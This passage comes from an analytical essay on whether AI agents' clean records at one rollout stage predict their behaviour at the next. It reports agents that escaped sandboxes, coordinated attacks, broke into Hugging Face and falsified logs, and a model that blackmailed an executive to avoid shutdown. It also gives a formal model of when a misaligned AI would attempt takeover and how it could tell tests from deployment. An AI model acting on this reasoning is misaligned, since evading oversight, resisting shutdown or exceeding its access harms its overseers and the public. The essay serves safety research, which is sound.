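But OpenAI had several earlier warnings. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some and failed to act on others. In late May, one of its teams saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. When OpenAI repaired the store in July, the leaders responsible for incidents still didn't realise how significant the messages were. The company closed the routes that agents had used, and agents with the same incentives found others,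 which fits Bensinger's complaint about local patches.

The gradual view relies on developers learning from each failure faster than the failures grow. In this case, developers also had little time to learn, since only two months passed between the first note in the store and the takeover of Hugging Face's servers. Meanwhile, OpenAI was still training the main model in an environment that sometimes rewarded it for breaking the rules, so the model may have been learning to break them.

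Failures outside the AI companies have mostly been smaller. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, searched more than 183,420 conversations with AI systems that people had shared on X between October 2025 and March 2026. They found 698 incidents of scheming or related behaviour, such as lying to a user or getting around a safeguard. None was catastrophic, but in some cases coding agents evaded restrictions on deleting files and destroyed important work.

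Monthly incidents rose 4.9-fold over the period, while posts discussing scheming rose only 1.7-fold. If greater interest had also increased reports 1.7-fold, incidents would still have risen about 2.9-fold. But more people were probably using agents, so the rise doesn't show that any given agent had become more likely to misbehave.

The researchers collected posts by searching for words related to scheming, so their sample can't show how common such behaviour is in ordinary use. They also counted behaviour that was only misaligned or only covert. Incompetence may explain many of the more severe cases, since an agent that deletes the wrong files may have misunderstood its instructions. Still, the study supports the expectation that wide use will expose many small failures before a very large one.

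### How a mistake can make access jump

None of Anthropic's rollout plans gave these models internet access during the exercises. But as soon as somebody set up the exercise wrongly, their actual access jumped from a few fictional machines to the whole internet. The models had not changed, and nobody had decided to trust them further.

OpenAI's case is less clearly a jump caused by a mistake. The company had deliberately given its agents access to the software store and the shared login, and the agents needed considerable skill to get from there to the internet, so a weaker model with the same access would have had a smaller opportunity. As far as anyone knows, the agents' access also grew in several steps between May and July.

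An individual agent's access, though, could jump when it found the message board. Suppose each of 1,200 agents had a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a way into a company. If they worked alone, about one of them would get in on average. If they shared every discovery, there would be about a 70% chance that all 1,200 could get in. Sharing would therefore raise each agent's chance of access from 0.1% to about 70% in a single step.

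Similarly, METR's timeline shows that about 20% of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack when one agent confirmed on 11 July that it could read files on Hugging Face's servers. The share then rose rapidly to over 90%. Most of the agents did not have to find the exposed logins or the weakness in the servers, because they gained access to what hundreds of others could already reach, as a computer does when it gains one link to a large network.

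Access could also outlast the agents that gained it. On 19 July, agents using a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in OpenAI's store and used it to regain administrator control. A company that assessed this model by itself would have missed the part of its opportunity that came from the earlier agents' work.

OpenAI warns that security gaps often arise from human error, or from several apparently unrelated changes made over days or weeks. Such gaps may be hard to avoid in a large system. In a hypothetical system, 200 settings must all work to keep an agent off the internet, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing in any month. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least one within a year is about 91%. Adding a separate barrier that stops the agent after 99% of failures lowers the chance that it gets out that year to about 2.4%.

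This is why OpenAI recommends several independent controls and wants AI agents to test them continually. But the calculation assumes that the extra barrier fails at random, and agents that look for weaknesses in it, as OpenAI's did, could make it fail much more often. A company might still limit the effects of a mistake by isolating agents from one another, or by giving each test a fresh copy of the store that later tests can't read.

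A staged rollout offers little protection against such mistakes. A company might review an agent's conduct before granting each new permission and find nothing wrong, because the agent has never had a chance to misbehave. If a setting then fails between reviews, the agent could gain more access than the next three stages would have given it.

### Changing the situation but not the model

The incidents can't show how much an agent's behaviour depends on its situation, because the models, tasks and access all differed. After the attack, OpenAI ran a more controlled comparison, giving agents ExploitGym tasks and measuring how often they broke into systems outside the task. In preliminary results, the rate could fall by more than 99% when the agents ran with the instructions and software from OpenAI's coding product instead of the lighter instructions it uses for research.

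OpenAI takes this as evidence that its products are safer than its research environment. This is also evidence that a model that behaves well in a product may not do so when it runs without those instructions. The experiment changed the agents' instructions and the software around them, but not how much they could gain from misbehaving or whether they could get away with it.

A hundredfold reduction might not be enough by itself if a company runs tens of thousands of agents. As a crude estimate, it would have left seven of the 700 agents that joined the attack. Seven agents might never have organised anything so large, but one agent found both the exposed logins and the first weakness in Hugging Face's servers, and the others could then copy its work.

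An agent's opportunities also depend on how long it can work. OpenAI let agents reason for different lengths of time on the ExploitGym tasks, some for far longer than it allows customers' agents to. Agents with more time were more likely to probe their sandboxes and end up on the message board. A company could therefore see new kinds of misbehaviour if it gave an agent more time but no new tools.

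In an earlier Anthropic experiment, *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), researchers put Claude Opus 4 in charge of a fictional company's email, where it learned that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. They told it to consider whether it was in a test before it acted. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being tested.

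The gap suggests that tests can make a model look safer than it is. But the researchers did not control which runs the model considered real, so something else in its reasoning may have led it both to accept the scenario and to choose blackmail. In Anthropic's incident a year later, Mythos 5 went ahead with an attack after deciding that the internet was simulated. Believing that a situation is a test can therefore make a model either more cautious or less.

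### Why none of these was a decisive opportunity

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had no realistic chance of overpowering humanity and little reason to try, because they were trying to get a passing score on a test. A system with that aim might break into a company for a clue about the scorer and still have no use for control of a government. The incident is therefore no evidence that these agents would have attempted a takeover if they could, or that a system with longer-term aims would refrain from seizing more power.

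People also learned of these incidents partly because the agents were conspicuous. They crashed a server, sent tens of thousands of messages and described their plans openly in their reasoning. Many did try to falsify the records of their actions, and METR found at least small tests of this in about 7% of the records it examined. In the cases METR saw, the agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer rather than people. The incidents are therefore weak evidence of how soon a company would notice agents that hid from human investigators and waited for a better chance.

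METR did not investigate whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. OpenAI had withdrawn the main model, so METR's team could review what it had done but could not test it in new situations. Even with access, they could not safely have given it a real chance to cause a catastrophe.

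## What good behaviour at one stage says about the next

A company deciding whether to widen an agent's access usually has plenty of evidence from tasks that went well. If an agent has completed n independent tasks without a failure, the company can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 3,000 such tasks, the limit is about 0.1%, because an agent with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of completing them all without a failure.

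The limit applies only to tasks of the same kind. Suppose one ordinary task in a million gives the agent a serious opportunity to do harm, for example by exposing an administrator's password. The chance that 3,000 tasks included one such opportunity is about 0.3%. The company would need about three million tasks to be 95% sure of having included one. To show that the agent takes fewer than one serious opportunity in ten, the company would need about thirty such opportunities, or thirty million tasks.

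The tasks also have to be independent. If the 3,000 were thirty variations on each of a hundred exercises, and the agent behaved the same way on every variation of an exercise, the company would have only a hundred independent results, and the limit would be about 3%.

A test can be too short even when its tasks are the right kind. *Deployment Awareness Matters More Than Evaluation Awareness* calculates that an AI that misbehaves once in 10,000 interactions would get through 1,000 tests without misbehaving about 90% of the time. In a product that handled a million interactions a day, it would misbehave about 100 times.

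Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, learned more from a small test by estimating the probability that each request would produce a harmful answer, which may be far too small to show up in one try, instead of recording only whether an answer was harmful. The highest of these probabilities grows regularly with the number of requests, with each tenfold increase in requests shrinking the probability's logarithm by about the same factor. Suppose the riskiest of 100 requests has one chance in a million (10⁻⁶) of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk by a third, so the riskiest of 10,000 requests should have about one chance in 460, and the riskiest of 100,000 about one in 60.

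Jones and colleagues used 900 requests to forecast the risk across 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk. The method also worked for some power-seeking actions. But it assumes that test and deployment requests come from the same distribution. That is reasonable if a company is about to triple its number of users, but much less so if it is about to give the agent a new permission.

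### When a misaligned system would act

A failure rate is a sensible way to summarise the behaviour of an agent that makes mistakes at random. But a misaligned system that weighed its prospects would behave well until it expected to gain by misbehaving, so its failure rate could stay at zero for a long time and then rise abruptly.

Suppose such a system can try to seize power now or wait for one later chance. Success is worth V to it, and failure costs it L, perhaps because its developer would shut it down. Its present chance of success is p and its later chance is q. The chance that it survives unaltered until then, without its developer retraining or replacing it, is s. On average an attempt now is worth pV − (1 − p)L, and waiting is worth about sqV. The system therefore acts now if

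p > (sqV + L) / (V + L).

The table gives the threshold that p must exceed when V = 1, L = 0.2 and q = 0.8. These values are invented.

| Chance of surviving unaltered (s) | Present chance of success at which it acts | How often an attempt at that point fails |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 77% | 23% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 10% | 23% | 77% |

Waiting is worth slightly less than sqV, because the later attempt could fail too. Accounting for this would lower the middle bar from 50% to about 48%.

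A system that expects to be replaced has less to gain by waiting for a good chance of success than one that expects its developer to leave it alone. It therefore attempts catastrophic action earlier and fails more often, which gives people a warning.

The model also explains why smooth growth in opportunity can produce a sudden change in behaviour, as it did for the AI that waited for a 23% chance. Suppose the four stages of a rollout raise the chance that a takeover would succeed to 15%, 30%, 45% and 60%. An agent that acts only when the chance is at least 50% has the same record after three stages as an agent with no harmful aims, then attempts a takeover at the fourth.

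The bar can move even if the agent's access stays the same. If the developer announces that it will retire the agent next month, s might fall from 50% to 10%, and the bar from 50% to 23%. An agent with a 30% chance of success would then go from perfect conduct to attempting a takeover.

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) gives an early version of the condition for waiting, which is that the system must expect, rightly or wrongly, that the threat of modification will eventually end. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an AI that has found a way to tamper with its own reward. Because people would shut it down if they found out, it hides its intentions until it has a workable plan for taking over.

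*Can the AI afford to wait* gives reasons why a real system might be less patient. Training might accidentally change its goal, or the company might abandon the system because a better model appeared or the board dismissed the chief executive. So the first AI to attempt a takeover might be worse than people at many tasks.

Whether a system attempts a takeover early also depends on what it expects of its successors. *A “weak” AGI may attempt an unlikely-to-succeed takeover* argues that an AI would have good reason to try early, even at poor odds, if it expected later models to want entirely different things. If it expected them to share some of its aims, it could leave the attempt to them. Suppose there is an even chance that the developer replaces the agent, but a successor would have the same later chance of takeover, and the agent would value the successor's takeover 80% as much as its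 own. In the formula, this is equivalent to raising s from 50% to 90%, which raises the bar from 50% to 77%. Frequent replacement therefore brings early warnings only if the new models differ enough from the old ones in their aims.

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, reaches a different result with a model in which confrontation always succeeds. The AI earns a reward r at every step, people may shut it down at any step, and it can end that risk by confronting them, at a one-time loss of C. If the chance of shutdown is 1% a step and the AI values each step's reward at 99% of the previous one's, cooperating forever is worth about 50r and confronting people immediately is worth 99r − C. The AI therefore confronts them immediately if C is below about 49r, and otherwise never does.

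If Saklakov's model were right, good behaviour now would be strong evidence of good behaviour later, because an AI that had not confronted people on its first day would have no reason to do so later unless its circumstances changed. But this result depends on the assumption that success is certain, whereas a weak system's main reason to wait is that its odds of success may improve.

### How well real systems fit the model

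The act-or-wait model treats takeover as all or nothing, but smaller gains would serve many aims. Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) describes a model that wants to make at least one paperclip. It could always use more power to make spares, but if it can make a dozen now, a small chance of joining a takeover later is probably not worth pursuing. In the example above, waiting is worth only 0.08 to a system with a 10% chance of surviving unaltered, so it would rather steal something worth 0.1 if it could do so at little risk. With a 90% chance of surviving, waiting is worth 0.72, and the system would not steal if doing so might expose it.

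A commenter on *Can the AI afford to wait* adds that an AI weaker than the rest of the world combined would probably consider other ways of getting what it wants before attempting a risky takeover. Some of these would involve openly admitting that its values differ from people's. Graded aims therefore give a reason to expect early, visible misbehaviour. But developers train away the misbehaviour they see, so the misaligned systems that remain might be mostly those with a reason to wait.

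A system may also misjudge its chances of success. Commenters on the same post disagreed about how much this matters. One expected some early systems to try too soon and others to wait too long, whatever the best choice was. Another thought that any system with more than about a 5% chance of disempowering humanity would reason quite well. Someone suggested in reply that such a system could still reason badly about its own values and future selves, because its training might not have selected for reasoning well about them.

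Errors in systems' estimates of their own chances would make early attempts more common. Suppose a thousand different systems each have a 10% chance of success and would act if they put that chance at 50% or more. If their estimates are scattered around the truth with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, about four of them will overestimate their chances enough to try. There is about a one-in-three chance that at least one of the four succeeds. Copies of a single model would mostly share the same error, so they might all try or all wait.

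Misaligned models could also differ in how high a chance of success they wait for before acting. Suppose ten such models would act when their chance reached 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95%, with all their chances rising together. The first two attempts would both fail about 81% of the time, but the first five would all fail only about 22% of the time. People would probably get one or two warnings from failed attempts, but could not count on more.

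Current models may not make such calculations. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 seem to have been persisting at a test, as their training had encouraged them to. If misbehaviour is a habit, it should appear whenever circumstances trigger it, so the failure rate on ordinary tasks becomes a more useful guide to behaviour at the next stage. *Bounding eval awareness of ~human-level AI across the safe-to-dangerous shift* raises a more worrying possibility, that a language model behaves more like a simulator of characters than like a single agent. A coherent agent with bad aims would probably slip up at some point, but a simulator might take on a misaligned character at random during deployment, with no warning in training.

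### Why a test can't reproduce a real opportunity

In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. Researchers had noticed the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on the open road, which was safe because a few polluting journeys do little harm. Nobody can safely test a powerful AI in the same way, by giving it a real chance to cause a catastrophe and seeing what it does.

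A safe test of an untrusted system has to limit the harm it can do, while a useful deployment has to let it affect the world. This difference is called the safe-to-dangerous shift. It remains even if developers make a test more realistic by copying real websites, replaying past conversations or faking the replies of outside programs. A sufficiently capable system could look for this difference instead of for flaws in the simulation. It would need to recognise only some of the deployments that offered a good opportunity for catastrophic action.

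The shift also makes it hard to measure whether a model can tell tests from deployments. Researchers could compare its behaviour in a mock test and a mock deployment, but both have to be safe, so the model could correctly conclude that both are tests and still behave differently in a real deployment.

The shift from testing to deployment is a matter of degree, because a system can be given the means to do more or less harm. An agent with ten real dollars to spend is somewhere between a sealed test and full deployment. An agent may also gather evidence over time that it has been deployed. Its first hour in a real office may look just like its last test, but months of consistent messages, deadlines and consequences are hard to fake. Suppose an agent starts out 99% sure that it is in a test, and each day's events are twice as likely in a real office as in a fake one. After a week it would be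 about 56% sure that the office is real, and after two weeks more than 99% sure. Good behaviour in the first week might then be poor evidence about the second month, even if the agent's access never changed. An agent with no memory of earlier days would learn less.

Models already behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a discussion published by the research organisation FAR.AI, a researcher describes an experiment in which a model acted covertly more often after its reasoning about being in a test was removed. In tests of ten models, Anthropic found that more plausible scenarios and an automatic realism check both made models less likely to notice they were being tested. Such improvements make a test more informative about today's models, but they don't remove the difference in how much harm is possible from one stage to the next.

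Human experts could help estimate how visible that difference is. *Bounding eval awareness of ~human-level AI across the safe-to-dangerous shift* proposes giving a trusted team two kinds of computer environment, one where they could really browse the internet and run jobs on the company's machines, and one that was a test. If experts free to explore both could not tell them apart, an AI of about expert level probably couldn't either. Researchers could also train a model to classify records of the team's sessions, which might detect clues that people missed.

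The proposal is expensive and has weaknesses. Language models can infer a surprising amount about a text's origin from small clues and might use this ability to decide where to look next, which the human team could not do. The proposal's supporters expect sufficiently superhuman AI to recognise any test, and stress that a good result would not rule out scheming. A commenter adds that a misaligned model could wait for the most convincing situation among a billion deployments. Even if a company ran a million tests drawn from the same mixture of situations, there would be a 99.9% chance that the most convincing situation overall was a deployment.

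*Deployment Awareness Matters More Than Evaluation Awareness* points out that a strategic AI would ultimately care about whether an action could backfire and how much it stood to gain, rather than whether it was in a test. The act-or-wait model measures the same two things. A closely monitored deployment may therefore be more like a test than an unmonitored deployment, and removing a monitor could change an agent's behaviour as much as releasing the agent to the public.

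### Whether small stages close the gap

With ten stages instead of two, each stage is more like the next, but the differences still add up. Suppose each of ten small increases in access has an independent 2% chance of bringing out a new kind of bad behaviour, and a single increase ten times as large has a 20% chance. The chance that at least one of the ten small increases does so is about 18%, not much less than for the single large one.

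Small stages help mainly by letting the company learn between them. If it could notice and fix any bad behaviour after each of the first nine increases, before serious harm occurred, only the 2% risk from the last would remain. But the ten risks may have a common cause, such as a patient misaligned system. The company would then learn nothing from the earlier increases, and the whole risk would fall on whichever increase took the system past its bar for acting.

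Small stages make a patient system's first attempt more likely to fail, even though they don't make its earlier record more informative. Suppose a system acts only once its chance of success reaches 50%. If a stage raises that chance from 45% to 55%, the first attempt fails 45% of the time, compared with 10% if the stage raises it to 90%. The earlier record is equally clean in both cases, but with small stages the system is less likely to be far above its threshold when it first acts.

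The time between stages also matters if the agent knows what is coming. Suppose four stages would give it chances of success of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, with V and L as before. If it has a 90% chance of surviving each interval unaltered, it does best to wait for the last stage, where it fails one time in five. Lowering that chance to 50% makes the second stage its best choice, and there it fails three times in five. A company could therefore bring forward some attempts by retraining or replacing its models often, but part of the clean record would then belong to models it no longer uses.

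However many stages a company adds, one of them may be the first at which nobody could undo the result, as when Bob is promoted from governor to dictator. Making that stage small reduces how much changes at once, but the company will still enter it having only observed how the system behaves when the result can be undone.

### Reversible grants and limited stakes

Giving an agent access is reversible if the company can withdraw it before the agent does lasting harm, which depends on how quickly the company can react. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) said the company aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that an urgent alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. By November, OpenAI could stop research models from producing further output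 within 35 seconds of an order. An agent under these rules might therefore have about an hour after its activity is detected. That is short compared with a break-in that takes days, but long enough to send an email or a payment, which takes an agent a second.

Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports a test of OpenAI's new monitoring on the records of the Hugging Face attack. In the test, the alert came about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI built the monitoring after the attack and knew what it had to catch. The agents also hadn't known about the monitoring, so they hadn't tried to avoid it.

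Reversible grants suit a strategy of catching and correcting mistakes. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* compares this strategy to the barriers that keep a beginner's bowling ball out of the gutter. Developers who can't reliably train an aligned model on the first attempt might still detect a misaligned one and change course. The comparison works only if the barriers hold, and a misaligned system might look for a gap in them.

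A company can also test an agent with stakes that are real but limited, such as a budget it could steal. If the budget were $500, the agent would be right to think the money was real, and the company could afford to lose it. The company could then repeat the test with larger sums. If an agent misused one budget in 10,000 at $100 and one in 1,000 at $1,000, the company might expect it to misuse about one in 100 at $10,000, and stop increasing the budget.

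Results like these would reveal an agent with graded aims or a bad habit. If the agent misused nothing at any level, the company would have no trend to extrapolate, and couldn't rule out that the agent was like Yudkowsky's borrower, who repays ten dollars but might steal a billion.

### Measuring what an agent can reach

Companies can partly avoid having to predict an agent's behaviour by measuring its opportunities instead. If an agent could not cause a catastrophe with everything it can reach, its owner does not have to know what it would do with more access. Since a record of 3,000 clean tasks can't establish that the agent lacks the opportunity, companies would need other evidence, which they might get by mapping its connections and seriously testing whether it can break out of its restrictions.

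OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes having teams of the company's strongest models try to reach the internet, cross security boundaries and contact agents they should be isolated from. Finding a route is solid evidence of a hole, but failing to find one is weaker evidence that the system is secure, because a better model might succeed, or a misaligned model might find a route and not report it. Testers could plant holes to catch a model that hides what it finds, as they plant flaws to test reviewers.

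The company needs to repeat the measurement at every stage, and sometimes between stages, because a permission that was harmless in March may make a harmful plan possible in June. The measurement also doesn't measure the agent's propensity to cause harm, so if an agent is safe only because it can't reach anything important, that safety is no reason for the company to give it more access.

### Gates before grants that can't be undone

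Before giving an AI system power that it could not take back, a company has to decide what evidence would justify doing so. A gate is a fixed requirement for such evidence. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets gates at two levels of capability. OpenAI may not deploy a model that reaches the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. For a model that reaches the Critical level, the same requirement also applies during development.

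Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model as Critical for cybersecurity if, with little or no human guidance, it can find unknown flaws in secure systems or plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets. In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached this level, so it paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Pausing while the danger is uncertain gives more protection than pausing only once it is proven.

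These levels measure skill, so a model could receive far more access without reaching a new level. OpenAI has since described gates that also depend on access. A model moves from research, where it has no live internet connection during training, to use by the company's employees and then by outside customers, with a safety review required before each move. OpenAI says that at the second stage, employees may let the model use the wider internet and the company's messages, code and internal systems. The largest increase in opportunity for a harmful plan against the company itself may therefore come well before public release.

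OpenAI has also begun to use safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Because the context is part of the claim, a case written for one stage does not automatically apply to the next. A clean record can be part of the new case, but OpenAI would still have to argue either that wider access won't change the agent's behaviour or that the agent could not cause a catastrophe even if its behaviour changed.

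A gate can rely on the same reasoning as a staged rollout. In August, OpenAI held back its largest planned training run while it ran smaller ones to gather evidence of alignment. If alignment problems grow steadily with scale, the smaller runs should reveal them. But if a problem appears only at full size, or only in a model capable of hiding it, the smaller runs could all go well and the largest run would go ahead with the problem undetected.

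At some gates, developers also need to be able to return a model to an earlier stage. On 20 September a model in training reached the internet through a flaw in the network settings, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. The company could do this because the models were still on its own computers. Going back would be much harder after it had published a model's weights or dismissed the people whose work the model had taken over.

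Companies write most of these rules themselves, and can change them while a valuable model is awaiting deployment. OpenAI said in August that it would revise its framework to cover training and deployment together, which could make the rules stricter or looser. It has also promised that government agencies and independent organisations will test Astra's hacking skills before deployment. Outside testing offers some protection against a company weakening its own standards, if the company has to wait for the results before deploying.

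### What each side would accept as evidence

Someone who holds the gradual view, like Barak, can learn a good deal from clean records at neighbouring stages, especially if earlier failures were small and became rarer after repairs. The most informative result would be a correct prediction made before agents were given new powers, such as a forecast of how often they would exceed their instructions. Surprises that grew larger at each stage would count against the view.

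For Yudkowsky and Soares, no amount of good behaviour at earlier stages would be enough to trust a system that has a real chance of taking over, because a patient misaligned system would have behaved the same way. They could accept measurements showing that every system still had almost no chance of a takeover, but only as evidence that no system had reached that stage yet. They would learn much more from catching a system in a real takeover attempt at poor odds than from seeing one behave well. To trust a system that could take over, they would want a theory of its cognition good enough to predict what it would do then.

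Carlsmith's position allows a larger role for indirect evidence. He argues in *On first critical tries in AI alignment* that an untested step need not be worrying if failure is very unlikely. Strong evidence about how a model's motives work could therefore be enough to let it move to the next stage.

On the several-thresholds view, a company needs separate evidence for each way it could lose control. It can learn little from an agent's good record as a programmer about whether the agent could hide a copy of itself, and little from either about how the agent would use the authority to approve training runs. Some of the evidence also has to come from outside the company, as in the example of the nine banks that installed the same model.
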